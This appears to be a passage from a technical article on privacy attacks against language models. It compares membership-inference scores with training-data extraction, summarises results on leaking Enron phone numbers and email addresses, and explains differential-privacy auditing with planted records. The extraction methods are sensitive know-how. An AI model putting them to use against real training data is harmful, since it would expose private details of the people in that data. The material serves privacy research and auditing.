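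Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the LiRA and extraction attacks, and suggest that they may capture different signals of memorization. The experiment shows that a high LiRA score does not make a record extractable. It is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The model was small and saw each text only once, so it memorized almost nothing word for word, and a correlation would have been hard to see with so few extractable records. The test also started from records with high scores, so it doesn't show whether extractable records tend to have high scores.

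### Why the two can come apart

LiRA relies on a difference in loss between models, but extraction depends on the probability a model assigns to the text. To have a 1% chance of producing a specific 50-token sequence, a model must assign each token a probability of about 91% on average.

Suppose training on a blog post lowers a model's loss on a 50-token passage from 2.10 to 2.00 per token. The passage becomes e⁵ ≈ 150 times more probable, which may be enough to confidently identify it as training data if similar models rarely differ by that much. But the probability of the model generating the passage has only risen from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

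A model can also reproduce text that has a low membership score. For example, it may complete a common software license perfectly whether or not one particular file containing the license was in the training data. LiRA then correctly finds no evidence that the file was included, because the model's output reveals nothing about whether it was.

A more worrying case is a long document that contains a short secret, because a low score for the whole document does not show that everything in it is safe. Suppose a 200-token email contains a four-token phone number, and training raises the probability of each of those four tokens from 0.1% to 90% and changes nothing else. An attacker who knows the preceding text would now get the number about two times in three. But the email's average loss would fall by only 0.14 per token, much less than the usual difference between an easy text and a hard one,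 so the loss attack would probably miss it.

### Membership scores as a filter for extracted text

Attackers can also use the scores after extraction, to decide which of a model's outputs are real training text. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). They used 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge that each occur only once in the Pile. The attacker knows the first 50 tokens of a passage, has the model generate 20 continuations, and must pick the true one.

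Picking the continuation with the highest probability was right for 50.8% of the passages, and using the best membership score raised this only to 51.3%. The success rate rose with model size, from 19.8% at 125 million parameters to 70.6% at six billion, but no membership score beat plain probability by more than half a percentage point at any size. The challenge's organizers chose passages that are fairly easy to extract, so these rates are weak evidence of how often extraction would succeed on an ordinary web page.

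Al Sahili and colleagues then took the top-ranked continuation for each passage and used the scores to separate correct continuations from wrong ones.

| Score | AUC | Correct continuations kept when 5% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the prefix | 0.826 | 37.2% |
| S-ReCaLL | 0.879 | 40.9% |
| Min-K% | 0.839 | 38.3% |
| ReCaLL | 0.688 | 16.5% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.557 | 6.5% |

S-ReCaLL, the paper's own variant of ReCaLL, compares how probable the continuation is after its true prefix with how probable it is alone. Without a filter, about 508 of the 1,000 continuations are correct. With S-ReCaLL, the attacker keeps about 208 correct continuations and 25 wrong ones, so 89% are correct. Plain probability gives 189 and 25, or 88%. Filtering clearly helps, but the choice of score matters little. Min-K%++ probably fails because its correction for uncertainty weakens the signal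 on text that the model has almost memorized.

These AUCs are far above the 0.50 to 0.52 that the loss attack gets on random pre-training text, but they measure something different. Every prefix here comes from the training data, and the "non-members" are the model's own wrong guesses. Some of the signal also comes from the text itself, since a word-count classifier without access to the model had an AUC of 0.642 on a larger set of 15,000 passages. The attack works well partly because half the candidates are correct before any filtering, while an attacker who tests arbitrary documents may face a base rate of one in a hundred or less.

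Much more can be extracted from models after fine-tuning. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models with LoRA for three passes on emails from the energy company Enron, including 2,000 emails with phone numbers. They gave each model the text before a number and let it continue with its most likely tokens. The Llama model with one billion parameters completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared in one training example and 73.6% of those that appeared in five. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 44.8% and 94.4%. The emails have long been public, so the base models may already have seen some of the numbers. Plain probability separated correct numbers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.906 and 0.913.

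### Names and numbers instead of documents

If a document's average score hides a short secret, a tester can score the secret alone. *EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) sets up such a test. The attacker has a sentence with one detail removed, such as "<full name> teaches at the University of New York", and a candidate for the missing detail, and must determine whether the training data contained the completed sentence. A member is the original sentence, and a non-member is the same sentence with another value of the same type.

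Their best attack compares the candidate e with a handful of plausible alternatives e′ in the same sentence S:

score(e) = log P(e | S) − log(average of P(e′ | S)).

A variant scores the words that follow the candidate instead of the candidate itself, since a model that trained on the original sentence should predict its ending better after the right name. Satvaty and colleagues trained Pythia models further on a data set of sentences with 56 types of personal detail. These are the AUCs after one pass:

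| Attack | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.518 |
| Min-K% | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.531 |
| Comparison with alternatives | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.561 |
| The same, scoring the following words | 0.556 | 0.622 | 0.607 |

Attacks designed for documents do barely better than guessing, and the new attacks are better but still weak. On the model with one billion parameters, the best attack identified 11.1% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At these rates, if an attacker has 100 candidate names for a sentence and one is correct, a flagged name is correct only about 2% of the time.

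Some of the signal may not come from training. The original detail often fits the rest of its sentence, as when a currency code appears next to the name of a country, and a random replacement may not. Even a model that never trained on the sentence could therefore assign the original a higher probability. This problem is likely to be worst for details with only a few possible values, such as sex or currency code, which also gave the strongest results. But the AUCs rose with every further pass over the data, which this mismatch alone would not explain.

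### Leaks that need no candidate

Every membership attack starts from a record that the attacker already has, but a model can also leak data to an attacker without one. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, 5,000 times with an empty email header. Its replies contained an average of 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

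Makhlouf and colleagues study membership inference, extraction and two other attacks under one threat model. They report that extraction increases with model size and repetition, while membership inference depends mostly on the data set and the attack. This is not evidence that the two vary independently, because their membership attacks test whether a document is in a retrieval system's database, while their extraction attack targets the model's training data. A comparison would need both attacks on the same training records.

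In one of the other attacks, the attacker gives the model something a person wrote and asks it to guess the person's age, sex or location. For example, a model could guess that a writer was in Qatar from a comment that mentions an "Industrial Area", a price of 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks, and the opening of the Asian Games in 2010. This attack leaks no training data. A model that had retained nothing about any individual could still make such guesses, even if membership inference against it did no better than chance.

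### Auditing with planted records

The link between membership and leakage is strongest in privacy auditing, where developers use an attack to test a claim of differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the ratio of TPR to FPR for any attack, so an attack that exceeds the limit shows that the claim is false. In the simplest design, an auditor creates a record, trains many models with it and many without it, and counts how often the attack flags the record as a member in each group.

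Suppose that the attack flags the record in 150 of 500 models trained with it and in 5 of 500 trained without it. The TPR is 30% and the FPR is 1%, so ε is at least ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.4. Both rates are estimates, however, and the auditor wants a bound that holds with 95% confidence. She therefore uses the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that are compatible with the counts, about 26% and 2.3%, and gets

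ε ≥ ln(0.26/0.023) ≈ 2.4.

With a typical δ of 10⁻⁵, the result is the same.

An auditor who knows what kind of noise the developer used can do better. *SnapAudit* (2025), which audits private systems that put sensitive examples in the prompt, uses a formula for Gaussian noise. It first computes

μ = Φ⁻¹(lowest TPR) − Φ⁻¹(highest FPR),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, and then converts μ into an ε for a chosen δ. The same counts give μ = −0.64 + 2.00 ≈ 1.35, which corresponds to an ε of about 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the developer had promised ε = 4, the general formula would raise no alarm, while the Gaussian one would point to a mistake in the code or the analysis. The stronger conclusion is valid only if the leakage really follows the Gaussian pattern.

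Training a large language model 1,000 times for an audit is impractical, so newer methods plant many records in one run, with a separate coin flip to decide whether to include each one. *UniAud* (2025) applies such a method to image classifiers and language models. It cites earlier audits that measured an ε of about 1.3 with black-box access and about 2.2 with white-box access, compared with a theoretical upper bound of 4. The bound may overstate the leakage from the actual training run, or the attacks and planted records may have been too weak to reveal it. *UniAud* also audits models trained without privacy noise to see how much leakage an attack can detect.

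The result of a privacy audit depends heavily on which records the auditor plants. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimizes pictures to leave a strong trace in an image classifier. Under one method of analysis, its lower bounds on leakage are several times higher than those of earlier work, which planted random or mislabeled pictures. The advantage was less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal. The developer's guarantee was the same whichever pictures the auditor planted, so an audit with ordinary pictures would have made the same training look safer.

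### What planted records leave out

An audit's lower bound means that at least one kind of record leaks that much. Most real records may leak far less, because auditors deliberately choose strange ones. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), which concerns language models fine-tuned on sensitive data, describes a tradeoff between strange records, which come closer to the worst case, and records that resemble the users' data, which are better for reassuring users that data like theirs is safe.

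One auditing method generates planted text by sampling from a language model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Because the text does not come from private data, auditors can read it and repeat it in the training data as often as they like. Repetition matters because real users may have the same address or account number in dozens of records, and a record planted only once is a poor measure of their risk.

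A low result can also be mistaken for a privacy guarantee. In the coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2, the standardized comparison with the twin caught 2.94% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Treated as an audit, this gives an ε of roughly ln(29.4) ≈ 3.4, without allowing for the uncertainty from having only a handful of false alarms. But the training added no privacy noise, so the theory guarantees no finite ε for that model, and a record unlike the inserted papers and web pages could leak much more.

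Only the theoretical upper bound on ε limits the risk of extraction. If a model is trained with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, adding someone's record to the training data can raise an attacker's chance of guessing that person's nine-digit identity number from one in a billion to at most e⁴ × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵, or about one in 100,000. An audit that measures an ε of 1.3 on planted records does not lower that maximum for anyone.
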